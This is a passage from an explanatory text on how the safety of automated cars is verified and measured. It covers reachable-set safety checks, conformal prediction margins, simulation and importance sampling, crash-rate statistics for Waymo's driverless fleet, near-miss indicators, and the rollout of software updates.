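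To find out how often the software would intervene in ordinary traffic, the team recorded a human driving a 17 km route to Munich four times, then analysed the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, the software rejected 101 of 6,157 checks. The team judged 47 of these rejections justified and 54 unnecessary. In the justified cases, the driver was following too closely (26), the sensors were too uncertain (18), or a pedestrian suddenly entered the road (3). Of the unnecessary rejections, 33 occurred because the software had no right-of-way rules. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The software never controlled the car on this route, so the drives do not show how well it prevents crashes.

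Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff also tested the method in 2020 on a virtual model of Munich traffic built from recorded test drives. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), TUM's summary of the study, the software looked three to six seconds ahead and prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

### When other people break the law

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff first assume that drivers do not reverse in a lane, enter a lane for oncoming traffic or accelerate beyond a set speed. If someone violates one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that person and enlarges the reachable set. In a simulation based on a recorded street scene, a pedestrian crossed on red about 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car's escape plan avoided a collision.

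The correction comes only after the software has detected the violation. Until then, the vehicle relies on an escape plan that is safe only if others obey the traffic rules, so the guarantee has a gap when someone first breaks them. Pek and Althoff say that if a collision happens, they can prove that another road user broke the rules. Pek (2020) therefore calls the guarantee legal safety in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*.

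The physical limits assumed in the models need as much scrutiny as the traffic rules. In the BMW experiments, the model capped pedestrian acceleration at 0.6 m/s² and speed at 2 m/s. A child running at 3 m/s would leave the predicted region even if the child broke no traffic rule.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets and escape plans to a car whose decisions come from a large language model. Its guarantee again covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and models.

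### Turning forecast errors into a margin

A learned forecast is less cautious than a reachable set because it predicts what people are likely to do. Conformal prediction measures how wrong past forecasts were and uses the result to set a safety margin. For a pedestrian's path over the next three seconds, it could work like this:

1. Engineers take 99 recorded encounters that they did not use to train the forecasting model.
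2. For each encounter, they find the largest distance at any moment between the forecast and the pedestrian's true position.
3. They sort these errors and take the 95th smallest, say 1.2 m.
4. The car then stays an extra 1.2 m away from each forecast position.

In a new encounter of the same kind, the pedestrian's whole path stays within 1.2 m of the forecast with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with N recordings and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The result holds for any forecasting model, but a poor model produces a wider margin.

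The guarantee is an average over encounters, so if one pedestrian in ten is a child, the margin could cover 99% of adults but only 60% of children and still reach 95% overall. High coverage also takes a lot of data, because a finite margin with 99.999% coverage needs at least 99,999 recordings.

The new encounter also has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that no one could tell from their statistics which was the new one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes that break this condition, including traffic density, visibility and social norms. A margin computed from encounters on quiet suburban streets therefore has no guarantee in a crowded city centre.

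### When the car changes what people do

The car's own driving can break the condition too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that how pedestrians cross in front of a slow car is poor evidence of what they would do if it accelerated. Suppose engineers reduce the margin from 2 m to 1.2 m after a series of cautious drives. The car now passes closer, some pedestrians jump back or hurry across, and the forecast errors grow, which changes the margin the car needs.

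Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, deal with this by repeatedly running the car with the current margin, recording new encounters and recalibrating the margin. If a 1 m change in one margin changes the next margin by at most 0.5 m, the changes at least halve each round and the margin settles. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But the guarantee they aim for applies once the margin has settled, and real people would encounter the car before then.

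To keep every round safe, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for people's reactions before changing the policy. Suppose a change of 1 m/s² in the car's planned acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m. If the new plan's acceleration differs from the old one's by at most 0.4 m/s², the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.2 m, so they increase a margin of 1.2 m to 1.4 m.

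They also account for the chance that the recordings were unrepresentative. For 99% confidence of 95% coverage with 1,000 recordings, their formula uses the 998th smallest error, whereas the basic method would use the 951st. They tested the approach on a car with one pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

The method's weak point is that it relies on a limit on how strongly people react to changes in the car's plan. A slight change in the car's speed can determine whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits, and the two possible paths are soon several metres apart. A limit that covered this would often be too large to be useful. The method also needs an initial margin that is already safe.

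Other methods adjust the margin continuously as the car drives. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AdaptNC, a recent method of this type, guarantees coverage only on average over the long run. A car could reach 95% coverage over a year even if its margin failed in every encounter in fog, as long as those were no more than 5% of all encounters.

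### Errors in measured positions

The methods so far assume that the car knows where people are, though not where they will go. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its method, Safe-RMM, allows measurements of other vehicles to be wrong by up to a known amount ε. A barrier condition must then hold for every true state that fits the measurement. If the measured gap is 30 m and the error is at most 3 m, the car must also be safe with a gap of 27 m.

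The policy decides whether to change lanes and how fast to go, and a controller with these barrier conditions steers and brakes. During training, an extra critic estimates how badly each action could turn out if the observations were wrong. The policy therefore learns to allow for such errors, although its training data contains none.

The tests of Safe-RMM used three connected cars in the CARLA simulator, with other cars standing in for human drivers. At an intersection, two of these other cars ran a red light. On a highway, one of three stopped and started. The tests added either random errors of up to 3 m in position and 3 m/s in speed, or steadier errors of roughly 4 to 5 in the same units. The table totals the collisions from all tests with errors.

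| Method | Intersection, no errors (50 runs) | Intersection, errors (150 runs) | Highway, no errors (50 runs) | Highway, errors (150 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe-RMM without the extra critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier barrier filter | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Hand-written rules with a robust controller | 2 | 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learned policy without a filter | 33 | 107 | 35 | 110 |

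The extra critic did not affect safety. It improved efficiency by about 4% at the intersection and not at all on the highway. Most of the safety evidently came from the robust controller, but cars following the hand-written rules also had a robust controller and still collided, so the choice of manoeuvre matters too. There were no collisions in 400 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% per run. The simulated humans followed a script, and each connected car knew its own position exactly.

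### Road users the car has not detected

A limit on measurement error does not help if the sensors miss a cyclist completely. If a building or a parked van hides part of the road, however, the car can identify the hidden area and plan as if someone were there. Suppose it needs three seconds to cross a side road. A hidden car travelling at 14 m/s would cover 42 m in that time, so the automated car needs a clear view of at least 42 m. If the hidden car could be travelling at any speed, no view would be long enough. RSS therefore lets the automated car assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, and another for pedestrians who might step out from behind a parked car.

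Failing to recognise a person in plain view is a harder problem, because nothing then triggers extra caution. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object with at least two independent systems. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100 million. But heavy rain or an unusual costume could mislead both systems at once, and the joint failure rate would then be much higher.

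### Late and lost messages

Connected cars can warn one another about hidden road users, but their messages may arrive late or never. A car that knows a message's age can work out where the sender might be now. If the sender was travelling at 14 m/s and could brake at 6 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², its possible positions span 16 cm after 0.2 seconds and 16 m after 2 seconds. A brief delay adds little uncertainty, but after a long interruption the receiving car may have to treat a whole junction as occupied. The calculation requires synchronised clocks and omits any vehicle whose messages have all been lost.

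*Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024) shows that connected cars can collide when they rely on outdated plans. In a simulation, vehicles planned at the same time, each assuming that the others would keep to their plans from the previous step, 0.2 seconds earlier. Two chose crossing paths and collided after one could not find a way to avoid the other. When the vehicles instead avoided one another's reachable sets, none collided, but one stopped before the intersection to stay clear of everywhere another might go.

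If a car's own sensors also fail, it has to finish its manoeuvre using its last observations. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* notes that there may then be no path clear of all the reachable sets. The best protection available is an escape plan verified before the failure, so Pek and colleagues propose storing one in a separate backup memory.

### When no move is permitted

Someone else's mistake can leave an automated car with no action that passes the check. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s when another car cuts in 15 m ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the automated car responds after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 37 km/h. The automated car had kept a safe distance until the other car cut in and ended its guarantee.

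When another road user breaks the assumptions behind a safety guarantee, the software must still choose an action. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) proposes heavily penalising violations of the safe distance instead of forbidding them, so that the planner can return its least bad option after an illegal cut-in. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Benciolini, Fink and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that switches to the path with the lowest probability of collision when someone behaves in a way its predictions did not allow. The method can also minimise expected harm, which might mean choosing a likely scrape over a less likely head-on crash. Both approaches are sensible, but neither restores the safety guarantee.

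Braking to a standstill is the usual last resort, but the place where the car stops can be dangerous. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend. A human driver approaching at 30 m/s, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 120 m to stop. If the bend limits the view to 80 m, the driver hits the stationary car at about 79 km/h. Under RSS, that driver might well be at fault. A level crossing or a smoke-filled tunnel is an equally bad place to stop.

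Designers can forbid escape plans from ending in such places, but the car then has to reach somewhere better. A lay-by 200 m ahead is 20 seconds away at 10 m/s, far beyond the three to six seconds that the Munich software predicts. Over 20 seconds, the reachable sets of nearby traffic would fill the road. In practice, the car has to drive there through a series of short plans, and on a road without a shoulder, each may still end with a stop in the lane.

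## Tests in simulation and crash rates on the road

A car that stops in a motorway lane may meet the conditions of a safety proof and still be hit from behind. The proof doesn't show how often such crashes happen, so engineers need other evidence, which they can get by simulating traffic, driving the car on a closed track or counting crashes on public roads.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
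|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether a claim holds in every state of a model | Whether the model matches the road |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in thousands or millions of scenarios | Scenarios nobody included, and errors in the simulator |
| Track test | How real tyres, brakes and sensors behave | Ordinary traffic and rare events, since each run takes time to stage |
| Road data | The whole system in the conditions it met, including problems nobody foresaw | Conditions it has not met, and events too rare to count |

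A proof can show that a car approaching a stationary lorry stops in time if it brakes at 6 m/s². A track test can show whether the car brakes that hard on wet asphalt. Simulation can vary the lorry's position and the car's speed, and road data show how often cars encounter stationary lorries and what happens when they do.

### Searching for failures

Simulation tests usually start from a list of scenarios, such as another car cutting in. Suppose engineers describe a cut-in by the gap, the two cars' speeds, the braking that follows, the grip of the road and the time of day. Ten values for each of these six quantities give a million combinations. Testing every pair of values takes far fewer runs but can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

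Scenario coverage is the share of the listed combinations that the engineers have tested. Full coverage gives no information about scenarios missing from the list, but driving records can help estimate how much is missing. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 300 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

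Most randomly chosen scenarios are easy, so engineers also search for failures deliberately. A program varies how one or more of the surrounding vehicles drive, runs the simulation, and keeps the changes that bring the tested car closer to a crash. Engineers have to limit what those vehicles may do, because otherwise they could cause a crash just by ramming the tested car.

*CrashDojo* (2026) applies such a search to learned driving planners in scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The tested planners collided in 177 of 300 runs, compared with 163 under SAFE-SIM, an earlier method, and 101 and 106 under two others. The vehicle that CrashDojo initially targeted never left the road, but under the two weaker methods it was off the road 2% and 4% of the time. However, other pairs of vehicles also collided in 200 of the 300 runs, so the traffic was not fully realistic. The collisions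 were also milder, with a relative speed of about 2 m/s at first contact, half that under the two weaker methods.

Developers can use a search like this to find what to fix, but not to estimate how often their car will crash, because collisions in 59% of deliberately dangerous runs are compatible with almost any crash rate in ordinary traffic.

### From dangerous scenarios to a crash rate

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After N runs, the estimated probability of a crash per run is

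(1/N) × [ I(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + I(x₂)p(x₂)/q(x₂) + … + I(x_N)p(x_N)/q(x_N) ]

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if not. If the test made a scenario 1,000 times more common than it is in traffic, a crash in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the tested policy crashes in 2% of those encounters and in no others. Its true crash rate is two per million encounters. In 10,000 ordinary runs, engineers would expect one case of hard braking and probably no crash. If they make the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs, they get about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by the true frequency of hard braking divided by its frequency in the tests, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two per million. Getting 100 crashes by ordinary sampling would take 50 million runs.

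The correction requires accurate values of p. If drivers brake hard in three encounters in 10,000 rather than one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. The test must also include every kind of scenario that can cause a crash. If it never includes a cyclist, the estimate leaves out crashes with cyclists. If the test makes a scenario too rare, a single crash in that scenario can greatly change the estimate. In the example, encounters without hard braking have a weight of about 2, so one unexpected crash among them would make the estimate about a hundred times larger.

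In a longer drive, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the surrounding vehicles' decisions. With 100 decisions, the weight is about 13,800 if every ratio is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9. A few runs with huge weights can therefore dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues made this approach practical for driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to choose dangerous manoeuvres, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the algorithm learned only from critical ones. When nothing critical was happening, the vehicles drove naturally, which kept the ratio at 1. The team tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, with computer-simulated traffic around it. The method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000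 times faster than ordinary sampling.

Later work has tested complete planning software in simulated traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 test episodes with the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or about once every 390 km, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. It received the true positions of all surrounding objects, so this figure excludes crashes that start with a perception error. Even if the simulated crash rate were wrong by a factor of ten, it would still be far above the human rate. However, a simulator with that much error could not show whether a better planner was 20% safer than a human driver.

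### Whether to believe the simulator

Engineers check a simulator by running the same test in simulation and in reality. If the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 16 m and the real one takes 18 m on the track, the tyre or brake model overestimates the car's braking. After correcting the model, they need to compare the simulated and real cars on new manoeuvres, because agreement on the original test shows only that the correction worked there. They can also check the sensor model this way, for example by comparing the distances at which the simulated and real cameras detect a pedestrian at dusk.

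Simulated traffic needs its own comparison with recorded traffic. The comparison needs to cover more than the average gap between vehicles, because a simulator can reproduce the usual two-second gaps but contain none of the half-second gaps that precede many crashes. Each successful comparison also supports only a limited range of uses. For example, good agreement on dry roads at 50 km/h doesn't justify predictions about icy roads.

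Simulated road users also have to react to the tested car. The simplest simulators replay a recording, so every other vehicle follows its original path. If the tested car brakes two seconds earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Engineers might discard such crashes as artefacts, but they could then miss a real problem with sudden braking.

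Simulated road users that are too cooperative cause the opposite error. Suppose 98% of real drivers make room for a merging car, but all simulated drivers do. A policy that relies on others to brake never crashes in the simulator but could crash in up to 2% of merges on a real road. The roundabout replay by Xu and colleagues has this weakness because their policies drove every car.

### What a record without collisions can show

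A test without any collisions still leaves room for a high crash rate. Suppose a car has the same probability p of a collision in every kilometre, and what happens in one kilometre does not affect the next. The probability of driving n kilometres without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n kilometres without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate at 95% confidence is therefore about

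3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a record without collisions would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

For the 115 km roundabout replay, the limit is 3/115, or about 0.026 collisions per km (one every 38 km). That is about 650 times the rate for human drivers in San Francisco. Lowering the limit to the human rate would take about 74,000 km without a collision.

The calculation assumes that the cars' outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for the replay. All the cars used similar filtered policies on the same roundabout, often at the same time, so one weakness could affect many of them. If the cars within each of the 112 recorded periods behaved alike, there would be only 112 independent observations, and the limit would be 2.7% per period. Similarly, repeating a simulation adds no evidence unless something varies between runs.

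Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same bound to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the distance needed was

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. The distance depends on the human death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and at the 2022 rate of 1.34, the distance falls to about 224 million miles.

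Even a very safe fleet could fail this test. The chance of covering 275 million miles without a death is only 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one twice as safe, and 74% for one ten times as safe. After one death, a fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to the human one.

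### Waymo's driverless miles

These distances seemed out of reach in 2016, but Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
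|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. Injury crashes fell the most at intersections, where Waymo had 15 compared with an expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

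The 82% reduction corresponds to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the count is about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. For serious injuries, the count is only 3 compared with about 58, so the interval for the reduction is wider, from about 85% to 99%. These intervals account only for chance variation in the crash counts, and errors in the human benchmark could be larger.

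The benchmark depends heavily on where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human average of 5.2. If the fleet has 2.8 crashes per million miles, it looks no safer than the city's drivers, although its rate is 46% lower than theirs would be on the same mix of streets. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive. It excludes freeways and uses only data from the counties where it operates. It could not adjust for the time of day because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages.

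Under-reporting biases the comparison in the other direction, by making human drivers look safer than they are. American companies must report even minor crashes of their automated cars to federal regulators, but human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury comparisons for under-reporting.

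Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles does no worse than these drivers, but looks twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers. Nationally, police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the wrong figure would change the result considerably.

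### Independent checks

Three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety dealt with under-reporting differently in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted only the 22% that met or might have met this standard, and compared them with police records of human crashes, which they did not adjust upward.

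Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval for the second difference includes zero. The study had only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate for these could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's longer record gives a clearer result, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists compared with an expected 65.

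Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in San Francisco had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, and much of the rest probably comes from the weight it gives to the busiest streets. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is lower than both benchmarks, by 90% against its own and 47% against that of Teoh and colleagues. The second comparison is harsh on Waymo because its rate includes injuries that police records would miss.

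Another independent analysis, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), compares the mix of crash types in federal reports from all operators with that in a national sample of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human ones. This agrees with the pattern in Waymo's figures, but because the analysis doesn't use mileage, it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

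Jang also found ways to misread the federal data. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party did. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so counting every towed car as a serious crash would make automated cars look worse. Operators also write the crash accounts, which can make automated cars look better. In 26 crashes the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but a language model that read the accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

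### Objections to the comparison

Empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure, which lowers the share of driverless crashes that cause injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the Waymo cars in their sample of driverless crashes had no occupants. In Jang's analysis of more severe crashes, someone was injured in 66% of crashes involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars, or 44% when the driverless car had people on board. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates between human-driven and driverless crashes.

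Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury, so cars driving without passengers cannot explain most of the reduction. This is good evidence that serious collisions happen less often, but it doesn't show how likely a passenger is to be hurt in one.

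A second objection is that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, distracted or speeding, so a fleet could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo accepts that whether its fleet drives better than a careful person is a different question, and says that nobody has the mileage figures needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. It has compared its software with a model of such a driver in simulation.

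The results also apply only to the system and conditions that produced them. Analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Remote staff can help a car in difficulty, so the crash rate measures the cars and their support together, not the learned software alone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports another criticism by Bryan Reimer of MIT, that the software kept changing while the cars covered these miles.

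Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Sataua describes how California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions. These drives would therefore add no crashes to a crash rate, and the published comparison would exclude them anyway because it covers only surface streets.

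### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injuries but gives no separate rate for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on average over the same distance in the same areas. Even if Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, there was a 33% chance of seeing no fatal crashes.

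At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If autonomous vehicles had two, that would still be too many to show a clear difference, because the 95% interval for a count of two extends to 7.2.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about familiar causes such as speeding and drunkenness. But the study began with crashes that people had caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

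### Near misses as early warnings

Operators track measurements called safety performance indicators while their cars are in service. Lagging indicators record harm, such as injuries per million miles. Leading indicators record possible warning signs, such as hard braking or a short time to collision. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner. *AgentDrive* (2026) treats a time to collision below 1 second as a near miss and below 0.5 seconds as unsafe.

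The European Commission presented a study of such indicators in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, summarises. The study used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to test how well different indicators distinguished crashes from normal driving. Each indicator's score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. An indicator no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

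Even with scores this good, most warnings can be false alarms. An indicator with an AUC of about 0.88 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, then in a million stretches the indicator would flag eight of the ten crashes and about 200,000 normal stretches. Operators can therefore learn more from a change in the number of warnings than from any single warning.

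Part of the score may also be guaranteed, since the distance to the vehicle ahead always shrinks just before a car hits it. The recordings are of human drivers, and an automated car that reacts faster may be safe at a distance that would be dangerous for a person.

A useful indicator must change with crash risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which studies hard braking as a sign of dangerous stretches of road, describes a long debate about whether near misses and crashes are different kinds of event. In an automated car, a safety filter that brakes hard to prevent a collision increases the count of hard braking while it lowers the number of crashes. A developer could also lower the count by making the car brake more gently and leave less room.

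Even a valid indicator needs a further calculation to give a crash rate. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most dangerous measurements and extends it to the point of collision. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, 100 below 1 second and 10 below 0.5 seconds. The count falls tenfold each time the threshold drops by half a second, so extending the pattern to zero suggests about one crash. Anis and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from automated vehicles' sensor data.

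The estimate is reliable only if the pattern continues beyond the observed events. If drivers nearly always brake hard in the last half second, the count may fall a hundredfold there instead of tenfold, and the true number of crashes would be a tenth of the estimate. Perception errors can make the estimate too low, because a car that calculates time to collision from its own sensors won't record a near miss with a cyclist it failed to detect.

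## Changing the driving software after release

Waymo's crash record covers several years of driving, during which the company kept changing its software. An operator may want to change the software to fix a fault, support another type of road or install a newly trained policy. How much of the earlier safety evidence still applies depends on what changed and how the operator rolled it out.

### Learning on the road or in the data centre

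A car could keep learning as it drives, adjusting its policy after every near miss. Each car in a fleet of 4,000 would soon have a different policy, and a policy that passed a test in the morning might have changed by evening. The early experiments at Wayve and Tianjin let a car learn this way, but with a person ready to take over.

The alternative is to record what happens on the road, retrain the policy on the company's computers and send one tested version to every car. The policy then stays fixed until the next release, though it can still respond to earlier events in a drive, for example by braking sooner after the wheels have slipped.

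Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, indicate that Waymo distributes its driving software in releases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) defines the affected software as all versions before the driverless release of 7 November 2024. That definition works only if all cars with the same release run the same software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) adds that newly built vehicles receive the latest release.

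### One update from start to finish

Suppose an operator's cars brake too late when others merge from short slip roads. The operator could fix this as follows:

1. The cars send in recordings of near misses at slip roads. They also send ordinary merges, so that the new policy doesn't learn to expect a close call every time.
2. Engineers retrain the policy on these recordings and in simulation.
3. They run the old and new versions through the same stored scenarios. These regression tests look for anything that has got worse.
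4. They install the new version on cars that the old version still drives. The new version receives the sensor data and proposes actions, but has no control.
5. They let the new version drive a few cars, then more.
6. They monitor those cars and go back to the old version if something goes wrong.

In the third step, an average failure rate can hide new faults. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40 of the same scenarios. If retraining fixed 25 of the old failures, the new version must fail 15 scenarios that the old one passed. This can happen because a neural network uses many of the same parameters in every situation, so training on slip roads can change how the car behaves at a pedestrian crossing. The intergovernmental International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) also warns that manufacturers can tune their software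 to a fixed set of scenarios, and recommends updating and randomising the scenarios.

The fourth step puts nobody at risk from the new version. But as with a replayed recording, other drivers react only to what the old version does, so engineers have to simulate how they would react to the new one.

A small release shows real reactions to the new version, but it produces too few crashes to measure a change in the crash rate. Suppose 45 cars, 1% of a fleet of 4,500, get the new version and each drives 150 miles a day. In a week they cover about 47,000 miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the operator would expect 0.03 of them. Even if the new version were ten times as dangerous, there would be a 73% chance of no injury crashes that week. Hard braking is a more useful signal at this stage. If cars running the old version brake hard once every 100 miles, 45 of them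 would do so about 470 times in a week. A 20% increase would add about 95 events, far more than chance would explain.

Going back to the old version helps only if the new one introduced the fault. If both versions have it, the operator has to restrict the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways.

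### Which guarantees carry over

| Evidence gathered with the old policy | After an update to the policy |
|---|---|
| Proof that a filter works with any policy | Still valid if the filter and its assumptions still hold |
| Verification of a learned barrier function | Engineers must repeat it if they retrain the barrier network |
| Safety margin based on forecast errors | Needs new recordings, because people may react differently to the new policy |
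| Simulated or real crash rate | Describes the old version |

The first row is the strongest argument for a separate filter, but an update often changes more than the policy. Suppose a filter's safety proof assumes position errors of at most half a metre. If retrained vision software is more accurate on average but occasionally wrong by a metre, the proof no longer applies, even though the filter is unchanged.

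Unintended changes to perception are harder to avoid in end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Japanese paper of October 2026 on these systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Retraining that model to merge better can also change what it detects, so a safety filter for such a car would need its own reliable source of positions.

A large fleet can rebuild some of its crash record quickly. If 4,488 cars each drive 150 miles a day, the fleet covers about 673,000 miles a day. Measured against the human rates in Waymo's comparison, it would need a little over a day without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human one. For serious injuries, it would need three weeks, and for deaths, about 13 months. If the operator released a new version every month, no version would drive far enough for anyone to judge it on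 deaths.

The old version's record is still a reasonable starting point if the two versions behave alike in nearly all tests. But most crashes come from unusual situations, where a small difference between versions can matter most.

### The same fault in every car

Cars with the same software tend to fail together, whereas a road closure that confuses one human driver may not confuse the next. The 26E035 filing lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway roadworks on three days: one on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May.

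Such clusters make it harder to tell whether a fix has worked, because a month without entries after an update is much weaker evidence than the number of cars involved might suggest. If 13 independent entries in 38 days were the normal rate, a month without any would happen by chance about once in 30,000 times. If the normal rate were three clusters in 38 days, it would happen about 9% of the time.

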